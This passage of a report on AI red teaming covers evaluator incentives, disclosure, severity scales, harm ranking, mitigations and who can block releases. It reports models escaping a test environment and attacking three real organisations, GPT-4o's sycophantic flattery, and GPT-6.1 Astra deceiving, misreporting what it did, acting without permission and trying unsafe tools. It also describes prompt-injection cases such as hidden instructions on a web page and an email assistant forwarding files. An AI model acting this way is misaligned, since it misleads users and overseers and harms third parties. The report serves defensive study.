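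Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Relative to the repeat measurements, auditors reported pollution 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher than auditors under the old system did. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut back.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore came at least partly from the change in incentives, not just from the new system attracting more honest auditors.

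Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. Their experiment also tested the four changes as a package, so it can't isolate the effect of payment. METR's refusal of company money matches only part of that package, because developers still decide whether to give METR access. A closer equivalent would be an outside body that assigned testers, paid them from a shared fund and checked some of their work.

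Checking a red team's report would be harder than checking pollution readings in Gujarat. Engineers there could visit the same chimney a few days later and measure the same pollutant, but there is no correct number of weaknesses for a red team to report. If a second team finds a serious flaw in the email assistant that the first team missed, the first team may have been lenient or unlucky.

Another difficulty is that only a few organisations can test a frontier model for biological or cyber risks, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms for hundreds of plants. Assigning testers at random could send the wrong specialist. Finally, Gujarat's regulator could fine or close a plant, so plants had a strong reason to respond to more accurate audits. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* notes that the regulator formally took part in the study from the beginning. Frontier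 AI developers rarely face a comparable regulator.

The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that auditors whom a company chooses and pays can produce badly misleading reports, and that changing their incentives can help a great deal. It doesn't show that AI evaluators are misleading anyone now, or that 80% is a reasonable estimate of how much they could improve.

### Reports from people nobody invited

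Researchers can also test a released product without an agreement with its developer, as Aim Security did with Copilot. Longpre and colleagues argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that AI needs a much better system for handling the flaws these researchers find. Software security has established ways to report a flaw, but someone who finds a problem in an AI model may not know whom to tell or whether the company will close their account or sue them.

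"In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough" proposes three changes. Researchers would use a standard report and follow agreed rules on how to test. Companies would accept reports of many kinds of flaw and give legal protection to researchers who act in good faith. Shared infrastructure would pass reports to everyone affected, because one attack can work on several companies' models and a report to a single developer would leave the others exposed.

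Unlike the four arrangements, outside reporting removes the developer's power to choose who examines the model. But people without an agreement can usually start only after release, and a company that invites reports has to find the few serious ones among many weak ones. The argument for outside reporting also rests on experience with other software, because Longpre and colleagues did not test their proposals.

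Some evaluators already have disclosure policies. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce tells developers about serious security flaws before publication if the warning is likely to reduce harm, but keeps the right to publish its research afterwards. AEF-1 requires evaluators to have a disclosure policy, which should make it harder for a developer to suppress a finding.

### Tests that reached real organisations

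Outside testing can also cause harm. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A contractor was running some of the tests. The models were supposed to stay inside a simulated environment, but mistakes in the setup let them reach outside it. The incidents went back to April.

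A contractor's technical competence matters as much as its independence, because each new organisation that runs powerful models needs to isolate its tests properly, and the developer may find it harder to check another company's setup than its own. The organisations that the models attacked had not agreed to take part. In August Anthropic said that it had halted external cyber evaluations, so the incidents may also have reduced outside scrutiny of the company.

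The danger in a cyber evaluation comes from giving a capable model a hacking task with an inadequate barrier around it. OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face during such an evaluation, so incidents in outside tests are not a reason to keep all testing inside the company. A contract for outside testing should say who checks the barrier before the test, who watches the model, and who can stop it.

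### What law requires and companies have promised

Most legal rules require developers to explain their outside testing but don't require them to do any. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When these developers release a new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer could comply by stating that none did. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows the same approach.

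NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law required third-party evaluations. Illinois may be an exception, since its SB 315 appears to require outside audits of large developers, but an audit requirement might not cover red teaming before each release.

The European Union's code of practice requires developers that sign its safety chapter to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks, in addition to doing their own testing. Developers can skip the outside testing if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator despite a reasonable search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The code also calls for giving outside evaluators free access after release and protecting them from legal action if they follow the rules, which is close to what Longpre and colleagues wanted.

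Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, while Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the EU's AI Act, but they can try to show compliance in other ways. According to NPR, the Act recommends outside evaluators but does not require them.

The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. Under it, a company could keep its promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator by having its safety practices reviewed, even if no one attacks a model. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its embedded pilot as meeting its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. The accord is easier to satisfy than the pledge because it does not require employee-level access.

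## How findings are ranked and turned into mitigations

The developer has to decide how serious each weakness is and what to do about it, whether an employee or an outside tester found it. Red teamers may also find more weaknesses than the product team can fix before launch, so the developer needs a way to decide which to fix first.

The company reproduces the failure, estimates how often it happens, rates its severity and assigns it to an owner. The owner chooses a mitigation, the company tests again, and engineers add the attack to the tests they run on every new version. Companies differ in the details and may combine some of these steps.

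### Reproducing the failure

Suppose a tester reports that an email assistant forwarded a private file after reading a stranger's message. The product team first has to reproduce the failure. Because a model's answers vary, the assistant may ignore the stranger's message on the next four attempts, and an engineer who tries only once might close the report as a mistake.

The tester can help by recording the model version, the developer's standing instructions, the filters that were on, the assistant's permissions and the whole conversation. The tester should also report how many attempts failed. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether "it forwarded a file" means the attack works half the time or once in two hundred tries.

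Bullwinkel and colleagues explain why harmful answers are harder to deal with than conventional security flaws, which engineers can usually reproduce, explain and rate. When a request produces a harmful answer, the testers may not know how likely it is to do so again. They also know little about why the model answered as it did, so they can't easily predict which other requests would have the same effect. People may also disagree about whether the answer is harmful, unless the company has a detailed policy.

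### How often the attack works

If each attempt at an attack succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. An attacker needs 69 tries for a better-than-even chance.

By the same arithmetic, a clean test result can only limit how high an attack's success rate might be. If the true rate were 1%, testers would see 300 failures in a row only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). So if they see no success in 300 independent tries, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tries, so after 30 clean tries, the attack could still work almost 10% of the time.

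These limits matter when a team checks a repair. Suppose an attack worked in 6 of 300 tries before the repair and in none of 300 after it. The repair very probably helped, but the success rate may have fallen only from about 2% to just under 1%.

The bound also covers only the kind of attempt that the testers made. If they send the same message 300 times, they learn very little about a reworded one. Real attackers learn from their failures and change their approach, so they can succeed more often than the test suggests. But if someone keeps trying to jailbreak a chatbot, the company may ban them before their hundredth attempt. That protection is weaker for the email assistant, because a scammer needs only an email address to attack it, not an account with the developer.

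### Published severity scales

Teams need to rank findings by severity as well as frequency. An attack that always makes the assistant tell a bad joke is less serious than one that leaks private files once in a hundred tries.

Security teams often rate conventional flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a score from 0 to 10. According to *Beyond CVSS*, a 2026 post by Intigriti, a company that helps others reward people for reporting flaws, the base score combines how easily someone could exploit a flaw with its effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability, meaning whether an attacker can read data, change it or stop the system working.

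A flaw in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service received the maximum score of 10, according to a record published by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. An attacker could reach the flaw over a network without an account or any action by a user, and could do serious damage to confidentiality and integrity. The record lists no effect on availability and no proven method of exploiting the flaw. A flaw can therefore score 10 for the damage an attacker could do, even if no one has done it.

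CVSS is a poor fit for harmful answers. A chatbot that encourages a distressed person to hurt themselves hasn't leaked or changed any data and is still running normally, so it would get the lowest possible impact score. Intigriti similarly notes that AI agents can produce harmful outputs while remaining technically secure.

Microsoft has developed its own scale for AI. In 2019 Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a guide to rating machine-learning flaws as a supplement to the company's existing "bug bar", its criteria for sorting security flaws by severity. Microsoft (2023) then announced a classification for AI systems that would give its engineers and outside researchers a common way to discuss the impact of a flaw. A later copy of Microsoft's classification includes these ratings:

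| Weakness | What the attacker can do or reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Take another user's data or perform privileged actions as that user, without the user doing anything | Critical |
| Prompt injection | The same, but the user has to do something, such as click | Important |
| Prompt injection | Only influence what the model writes | Content-related issue, assessed separately |
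| Poisoned model or training data | Affect decisions about other users, or content shown to them | Critical |
| Poisoned model or training data | Affect only the attacker's own results | Low |
| Extraction of another user's input | Confidential or highly confidential data | Important |
| Extraction of another user's input | General or public data | Low |
| Extraction of the prompt that contains the developer's instructions | Any data | Not in scope |

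The rating depends on the consequences, so the same technique can appear in several rows. A hidden instruction that makes the email assistant forward private files without any action by the user would be critical. If the theft works only after the user clicks on a link in the summary, it would be important. Microsoft wouldn't use this scale to rate a prompt that persuades the assistant to reveal its standing instructions.

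Microsoft says it also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, but the classification sets no success rates, so an attack that works half the time could get the same rating as one that works once in a thousand tries. Microsoft reserves the right to decide how to classify flaws that the list doesn't cover.

Sending content-related issues elsewhere leaves a large gap if there is no good scale for them. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that AI companies and researchers tend to concentrate on technical vulnerabilities, while most incidents observed in practice involve content safety. By 2026 Microsoft had added severity levels for content-related issues to its bug bar and aligned it with a central catalogue of dozens of risks, including psychosocial ones.

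Jailbreaks may get their own shared severity scale. The Resilient Cyber newsletter *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Anthropic proposed one in June 2026, modelled on CVSS, and was drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Such a scale would need to distinguish between a trick that gets one rude answer and a universal jailbreak that unlocks instructions for a weapon, even though both get round the same safeguard.

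A rating is useful only if it changes what engineers do. In its classification for online services, Microsoft says that it always prioritises fixing important and critical issues. Microsoft (2026) said in May that people were discovering vulnerabilities faster and on a larger scale, but that it was not changing its bug bar or its criteria for requiring a fix. If findings increase under the same criteria, repair teams will have to fix more issues.

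### Ranking by expected harm

A team with five important findings can't decide which to fix first from severity labels alone. One way to rank them is to multiply the expected number of attempts by the success rate and the harm from each success. In its guidance on AI security assessments, Microsoft similarly suggests using severity, likelihood and impact to prioritize security work.

The numbers in this example are invented. The email assistant is three weeks from launch, and testers have reported three weaknesses. The team scores harm to the user in points, with 2 for an insulting summary and 300 for a leaked file.

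| Finding | Attempts or uses per week | Success or failure rate | Harm each time | Expected harm per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's message makes the assistant forward private files | 500 | 10% | 300 | 15,000 |
| A stranger's message puts a malicious link in the summary | 10,000 | 2% | 50 | 10,000 |
| An ordinary email gets an insulting summary | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 2 | 2,000 |

By this measure, the file leak ranks first and the insults last. But the team also needs to know how long each fix would take and how much harm it would prevent.

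| Finding | Proposed repair | Harm removed per week | Weeks of work | Harm removed per week of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting summaries | Rewrite the standing instructions (removes 80%) | 1,600 | 0.5 | 3,200 |
| Malicious links | Add a filter (removes 60%) | 6,000 | 2 | 3,000 |
| Leaked files | Redesign the permissions (removes 90%) | 13,500 | 10 | 1,350 |

The order is now reversed. With three weeks left, the team can remove 7,600 points of weekly harm by dealing with the insults and the links. If it started with the permissions instead, it would launch with all three weaknesses.

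Ranking repairs by harm removed per week of work can also mislead when one large repair would use up all the time available. If the launch were ten weeks away, the team could finish the new permissions and remove 13,500 points, almost twice as much as the other two repairs together.

The team might also have missed a quicker option, which is to launch the assistant without permission to forward files. This might take one day and remove all 15,000 points. Users would lose a feature, and the table doesn't include that loss, so someone has to decide whether forwarding files is worth the risk.

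The inputs are often very uncertain. If the 10% success rate for the file leak came from 2 successes in 20 tries, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 32%. The expected harm would then be about 2,000 to 48,000 points a week, so the leak could be roughly as serious as the insults or far worse. The number of attempts may also change, since attackers who can no longer insert links may start trying to steal files.

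### Rare catastrophes and capability thresholds

This method fails for very unlikely catastrophes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten people a year try to use a model to build a biological weapon, and that a success would cause 100 million points of harm. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, the expected harm is about 19 points a week, and the team would fix the insulting summaries first. If the chance is one in a thousand, the expected harm is about 19,000 points a week, which is worse than the file leak. Nobody could say with confidence which chance is closer to the truth.

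Testing can't settle the matter either. Testers would need about three million independent tries without a success to put a 95% upper bound of one in a million on a success rate, and they can't try to build a weapon even once. A company also can't rely on learning from early failures, as it could with insulting summaries, if the first failure might kill thousands of people.

Some developers therefore use capability thresholds for these risks. Instead of estimating how many people will attempt something terrible and how often they will succeed, they ask what the model could help a person do. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, in its February 2026 version, rates a model as low, medium, high or critical for each dangerous capability. These are its two upper levels:

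| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Meaningful help to an expert with a new threat, or to someone with moderate skills with a known one | Meaningful help to an expert with a highly dangerous new threat, or a much easier path to a known one for someone with little skill |
| Cyberattacks | Meaningful help to people with low to medium skills in carrying out highly disruptive attacks | Meaningful help to people with little skill in exploiting major flaws, or new and effective strategies for well-resourced experts against hardened targets |
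| Advanced autonomy | Several days' worth of general human work, including recovery from complex errors, or the vast majority of coding tasks at an expert's level | Full automation of AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

Microsoft first screens its most advanced models with benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. It runs these benchmarks during and after the first phase of training, after later training, and before deployment. If a model shows frontier-level abilities, evaluators assess it in more depth. They try to bring out everything the model can do, for example by training it further on the task or connecting it to useful tools, because a determined attacker might do the same.

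The result is a pre-mitigation rating. A model that rates low or medium can go ahead with the usual safeguards, but one that rates high or critical needs further review and mitigations before deployment. The mitigations might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring for abuse, or releasing it only to trusted users. Microsoft then assesses the model again. If it can't bring the rating down to low or medium, it commits to pausing development and deployment until it can.

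Rating the model before mitigation shows how much depends on the safeguards. If a model could help a novice build a weapon but refuses to, its theft would be much more dangerous than the theft of a model that never had the ability, because the thief could remove the refusals and run the model without the filters. Microsoft therefore bases its protection against theft on the pre-mitigation rating. For a model at the high level, this includes encrypting the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and restricting who can access them.

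Thresholds are easier to work with than a guess about a one-in-a-million event, because experts can give a model realistic tasks and judge how much it helps. They still require judgement, because Microsoft doesn't define "meaningful" help numerically, and two experts could disagree about whether the same results show that a model has crossed the threshold. Microsoft says that qualitative thresholds give it flexibility while the science is still developing.

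The second rating, given after mitigation, is harder to establish than the first. Refusals and filters don't remove what the model knows, so a lower rating depends on how well they resist attack. As before, testers have to estimate how often attacks succeed and can't prove that the rate is close to zero.

Microsoft may also consider how much a model adds to the tools and information that people already have, including models that anyone can download. This avoids restricting a model that makes no difference. However, if every developer compares its model with its rivals' latest, each release may add only a little danger while the total keeps rising.

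The framework also has gaps. Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its list of dangerous capabilities in 2026, but has set no thresholds for them and says it is still researching how to evaluate them. The benchmark screening could also miss a model that is unremarkable in general but unusually good at, say, biology. Microsoft says it plans to move towards screening for dangerous capabilities directly.

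### Who owns the repair

The next step is to assign the finding to an owner, which can be difficult in a system with many parts. When the email assistant forwards a file to a stranger, the model team could say the application should have restricted the assistant's permissions. The application team could say the model should have ignored the instruction, and both could blame the filter. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that one attack may exploit several weaknesses and that one weakness may need several mitigations. The model, application and filter teams may therefore all have work to do, but one person should be responsible for making sure they finish it.

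At Microsoft, the red team reports problems and the product teams fix them. Some of what the testers learned can be lost in the handoff. Suppose a tester tried 40 wordings of an attack and six worked. She puts the clearest one in her report, and an engineer blocks it without knowing about the other five. The 34 failures would have been useful too, since they might show that the attack works only when the message looks like an invoice. By the time the engineer thinks to ask, the tester may be busy with another product.

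The specialists also can't learn which repairs to recommend if nobody tells them which ones lasted. If they don't come back to test a repair, the engineers judge their own work.

A company can avoid much of this by having the tester hand over all her attempts, explain them in person and attack the repaired product herself. These steps take time that specialists could spend on new targets. Microsoft's team carries out 100 operations a year, so two extra days on each would add up to 200 working days, or most of a year's work for one person.

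### A repair to the system: the video component

The owner can change the model, the system around it, or what the system and its users have access to. The repair to the video-processing application with the outdated component, for example, was a change to the system.

The component was an old version of FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program. The testers found it by scanning the services that the application used. Their malicious video file exploited a server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an outsider make a company's server send requests on the outsider's behalf. An attacker could use the server's access to internal resources to gain greater privileges. The Azure OpenAI flaw that scored 10 is a different flaw of the same type.

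Updating FFmpeg removed the known flaw. Isolating it from the network greatly limits what an attacker could reach through another flaw in it. Retraining the AI model would not have helped, because the flaw was in FFmpeg.

This finding was straightforward because the engineers knew the cause, a fixed version already existed, and they could check whether the application was using it. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say how long the fix took or whether the red team tried the attack again.

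### Repairs to the model: Phi-3

In 2024, Microsoft addressed weaknesses in the Phi-3 models themselves by alternating rounds of attack and retraining. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this a break-fix cycle, which continues until a model resists a wide range of attacks. Microsoft's staff needed several rounds because engineers can't fix a language model by finding and correcting a faulty line of code. They can train the model on better answers, but then have to test whether it has learned the general lesson and whether the training has caused new problems.

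An important advantage of repairing the model is that trained refusals stay with it in every product that uses it, although someone with a copy can try to remove them with further training. Microsoft let anyone download the Phi-3 models, so it couldn't count on other companies to add its filters.

Refusals cannot block every attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work showing that if a model has any chance of producing a particular answer, some long enough prompt will elicit it. They therefore see the aim as making attacks cost more than they are worth.

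Suppose a scammer earns $50 from each success and spends $1 on each attempt. If the attack works 8% of the time, an attempt brings in $4 on average, so the scam is profitable. If three rounds of testing and training each halve the success rate, it falls to 1%. An attempt then brings in 50 cents on average, and the scammer loses money. The same improvement would do little to stop someone who wants to cause a disaster and doesn't care about the cost.

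Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how many rounds Phi-3 needed or how far the success rates fell, so the case explains the method well but doesn't show how effective it is.

### Limits on access: Browse with Copilot

Browse with Copilot lets Microsoft's assistant click, type and move between tabs in the Edge browser. According to Microsoft's *Principles and approach*, the feature's developers identified prompt injection and privacy as risks. They then red teamed it with realistic attacks, added several layers of mitigation, and launched it as a preview with user controls and ways to collect feedback.

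Microsoft gives an example of the danger on its support page. A user asks Copilot to order the ingredients for a recipe, but the recipe's web page contains hidden instructions to visit another site and collect sensitive information. No one can check every web page in advance, so the developers have to assume that Copilot will sometimes read hostile instructions.

Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025) gives more technical detail about Actions in Edge, a similar feature that the company previewed in October 2025. Microsoft doesn't say there whether the two are versions of the same product. By default, the agent could visit only sites on a selected list unless the user approved another. Filters checked the pages it read for malicious text. A second model checked whether the agent had strayed from the user's task and, if so, asked the user whether to continue. The browser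 also stopped the agent from using saved passwords, downloading files or changing settings.

The filters have to detect an attack to stop it, but the ban on downloads protects the user even if every filter misses the attack.

How much protection several layers give together depends on whether they miss the same attacks. If three layers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only 0.1% of attacks get through. But an instruction disguised well enough to get past one layer may well get past the others. If half the attacks that pass the first layer also pass the second, and half of those pass the third, 2.5% get through, which is 25 times as many. A company therefore needs to test the layers together as well as separately.

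Browse with Copilot has similar limits. It can't use saved passwords, form data or payment details stored in the browser, and it asks for the user's attention before certain actions, such as buying something or sending an email. However, if the user is already signed in to a site that Copilot can reach, Copilot is signed in too, even without the password.

Microsoft acknowledges that risks remain. It calls the feature experimental, warns that hidden instructions may affect it, and advises people not to use it for banking or with medical records or government identity numbers. It also tells them to watch Copilot closely. The mitigation therefore depends partly on the user, which is a weakness because people use such a feature to avoid doing the task themselves.

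Microsoft also limits who can use it. In November 2026 the consumer version was rolling out only to Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers in the United States, with other countries to follow, and the business version was still a preview. According to Microsoft's *Configure browsing with Copilot*, the business version works only on sites that the employer has authorised, the user has to log in and approve the final step, and organisations in the European Economic Area can't yet join the preview.

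A limited release reduces the number of people an undiscovered attack can harm, but it doesn't make the feature safer for the people who have it. Microsoft's short summary of the case gives no attack success rates, so the public can't tell how much each layer helped.

### Testing the repair

After choosing a mitigation, the company has to check that it works. Microsoft's transparency note for the consumer version of Copilot includes testing planned mitigations in its definition of red teaming. A red teamer can look for a way around the mitigation, while the measurement staff measure how much the failure rate has fallen.

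The tests should cover the original attack, variations on it, and ordinary use. In the invented example, a filter removed 6,000 points of weekly harm from malicious links. Suppose it also blocks 0.5% of the million harmless emails that the assistant summarises each week, and each mistake does the user 2 points of harm. The filter would then cause 10,000 points of harm a week, more than it prevented, but it would still look successful in a test that included only attacks.

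Once the repair has passed, engineers can use a tool such as RAMPART to add the attack to the tests they run on every version. They should keep the harmless emails in those tests too, so that they notice if a stricter filter later blocks harmless messages.

### How many findings get fixed before release

Microsoft publishes the number of operations its AI Red Team carries out, but apparently not how many findings they produce or what share its product teams fix before release. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't give these figures either. Other developers have described individual fixes, such as OpenAI's response to the attacks CAISI found, but these cases can't show what usually happens.

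A fix rate would also be easy to misread. A company could truthfully say that it had fixed 95 of 100 findings even if the other five were the only critical ones. It could also raise the rate by reporting many trivial problems, or by counting a finding as fixed when an engineer had blocked only one wording of a prompt. To make the figures informative, the company would have to break them down by severity and by whether engineers had removed each weakness, only made it harder to exploit, or chosen to accept it. It would also have to report how many fixes had been tested by someone other than the person who made them.

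## Who can delay or stop a release

Some problems that red teams find are still unfixed when the launch date arrives. Someone then has to decide whether to release the product as it is, release a restricted version, or wait. A red team's influence on that decision depends largely on the authority the company has given it.

### Four powers

Suppose a red team discovers, a week before an email assistant launches, that a stranger can make it forward private files. The team might have the power to report the problem, demand a written answer, take the problem to someone above the product team, or block the launch.

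If the red team can only report its findings, the product manager may read them and launch anyway. Builders lose little by cooperating with such a team, so they are likely to show it unfinished work and talk openly about their doubts. The testers may become discouraged if nothing changes, or start to exaggerate how serious their findings are.

If testers have a right to a written answer, a named person has to say whether the company will fix the problem or accept it, and why. A manager who would have let the matter drop in a meeting may hesitate to sign a statement accepting that strangers can read customers' files. The testers also have to describe the problem precisely enough for someone to answer it. But a busy product team could send back the same two sentences for every finding, and it will get away with this unless somebody outside the team reads the answers.

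A team with the power to escalate can take a finding to a senior executive or a board committee without the product manager's permission. This power can work even when nobody uses it, because a manager who expects a finding to go higher has a reason to resolve it first. It is much less effective if the executive has as much at stake in the launch as the manager does. If testers escalate every month, people may stop listening to them and developers may stop helping them.

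A company can let a red team block a release by giving it a right to object or by requiring its approval. With a right to object, the team has to step in to stop a launch, so the product ships if the team runs out of time. If approval is required, an unfinished test delays the launch, which gives the builders a reason to hand over the product early.

Giving a red team the power to block a release should encourage developers to fix problems before the team arrives, but it also gives them a reason to show the team less. Suppose the email assistant's developers know about a doubtful feature that the testers haven't noticed. If the testers can only report, mentioning the feature might carry a 5% risk of a six-week delay, or 0.3 weeks on average. Keeping quiet might carry a 10% risk that someone discovers the feature later and causes a ten-week delay, or one week on average, so the developers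 do better by speaking up. If the testers can block the launch, the risk from speaking up might rise to 40%. The average delay would then be 2.4 weeks, longer than the one week from keeping quiet.

Testers are more likely to find hidden features if they can read the code and logs without asking. In this example, whose numbers are invented, a product team again does better by disclosing a feature than by hiding it once the chance of discovery passes 24%. A company that lets its red team block launches should therefore also give it direct access to the code and logs.

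The power to block a release also changes how testers behave. They could become too cautious, because people will probably blame a tester who approves a product that later leaks files, but few will ever know that a tester held back a safe product for a month. Colleagues push testers towards approval, since every objection now delays somebody's launch. Some of the red teamers interviewed in China felt such pressure even though they had no power to block a release.

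None of the four developers discussed below appears to have published a comparison of these arrangements, so claims about how they affect behaviour rest on reasoning rather than measurement.

### Who decides at four developers

At all four companies, executives or a corporate body make the final decision on the most advanced models. Testers supply evidence.

| Developer and version | Who makes the case | Who decides | Who oversees the decision |
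|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Not named | The executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Internal audit and the board |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | A board committee on safety and security |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Staff who report on the model's capabilities and safeguards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board |
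| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Staff who prepare a safety case, an argument that the risks are acceptable | The "appropriate corporate governance body" | Not named |

The table's entries for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe 2025 texts. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and either of the other two companies may have changed the details of theirs.

Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, staff send the officers the model's risk ratings before and after mitigation, along with a recommendation. To recommend release, staff must argue that the mitigations have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the company can release the model securely. The officers must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out everything the model could do.

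Red teaming happens earlier, when evaluators assess a model's dangerous capabilities. They plan their attacks around particular scenarios and kinds of attacker, and record any doubts about their methods with the results. For models with a high rating, Microsoft also has security red teams imitate people trying to steal the model. A tester's doubts can therefore reach the officers, but Microsoft doesn't say that the officers have to answer them in writing. Any employee may raise a concern through the company's reporting channels, anonymously if they wish, and Microsoft says it protects those who do from retaliation.

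Microsoft's testers can report their findings and, like all employees, raise concerns with people above their managers. The framework gives no red team the power to block a release.

Siva Kumar told El País in 2026 that a product with serious unmitigated risks does not launch. For frontier models, the framework partly supports this, because Microsoft promises to pause a model if it can't reduce the risk enough. But executive officers or their delegates decide whether the risk is low enough. His statement could be true even if his team has no formal veto, because executives might always follow its advice. The framework doesn't settle whether his statement is true of ordinary products such as the email assistant, which go through other reviews.

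OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about a model's capabilities and how well its safeguards work. The evidence on safeguards includes red-team results. The group can recommend against a release, but the chief executive can decide otherwise, and the board can reverse that decision. Since September 2024, the board's safety committee has also been able to delay a launch until the company deals with a concern. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI retested the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new automated attacks. It hasn't said which result would have stopped the launch.

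Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, red teamers had to help show that realistic attackers were very unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from a model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decided whether the safeguards were sufficient. At Google DeepMind, the specialists who withhold their prompts from the model team produce results for release decisions.

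The people who decide can also approve a limited release. OpenAI at first gave only a group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, with wider access for defensive work to follow. A company may be more willing to act on a red team's objection to one ability if it can restrict that ability and still launch.

### GPT-4o and the testers who thought something was off

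On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, and in early May it published an account of what had gone wrong.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, and some thought its behaviour felt slightly off. But they were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy.

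The company therefore had to decide whether to rely on good numbers or heed a vague warning. It relied on the numbers, and later said this was "the wrong call".

Part of the failure was that nobody named the problem and no test measured it. The testers' unease did reach the people deciding on the launch, who did not act on it, even by waiting a few days to find out what the testers had noticed.

A veto might not have helped. A tester who can say only that a model "feels off" may be reluctant to stop a launch that users seem to want. The right to a written answer might have helped more, because someone would have had to explain why the user trial outweighed the experts' impression. The trial measured whether people liked the model's answers, and people tend to like flattery, so it was a poor way to detect it.

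OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measurement or testers' impressions, and even if user trials looked good. The company gave evidence like the testers' more weight but did not give the testers a veto.

### From months of testing to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. People familiar with the tests said testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some testers of o3, a later model, were getting less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

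OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

Both accounts could be largely correct. In an afternoon, software can repeat known attacks that once took people weeks, so a shorter test isn't necessarily worse. It is less clear that automation could replace the two months it took to discover something unexpected in GPT-4. The newspaper's sources were mostly anonymous, and neither side published a comparison of what the long and short tests found.

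If testing did suffer, testers were less able to find problems, which also limits what they can report and what executives can act on. However much authority a red team has, it can't use it on a weakness it hasn't had time to find. A right to object and a requirement for the team's approval also differ most when time is short. A team that can only object will probably have no objection to raise after four days of testing, while a team whose approval is required can say that it hasn't finished.

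### The trial in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In June 2024, The New York Times reported that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, which some OpenAI employees believed contained an early GPT-4. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the newspaper he had heard that Microsoft hadn't obtained the board's approval. He also said the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the tests.

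Microsoft at first disputed the account but reportedly later confirmed the early tests. Kokotajlo was partly repeating what others had told him, so the details of the board's response are less certain than that the trial took place.

On this account, the failure came before anyone could report a finding. The board seems to have had the strongest of the four powers, but it couldn't use that power on a trial it didn't know about. If it took no action afterward, the next team in a hurry would have had less reason to ask. A company can guard against this with a technical control, such as blocking its servers from running an unreleased model for customers until an approval is on file, so that the board's power doesn't depend on every product team remembering to consult it.

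### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most capable model. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes inaccurately reported what it had or hadn't done. It continued tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

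These were alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. They overlap with red teaming but don't require anyone to play an attacker. It is unclear from the published accounts whether a red team took part.

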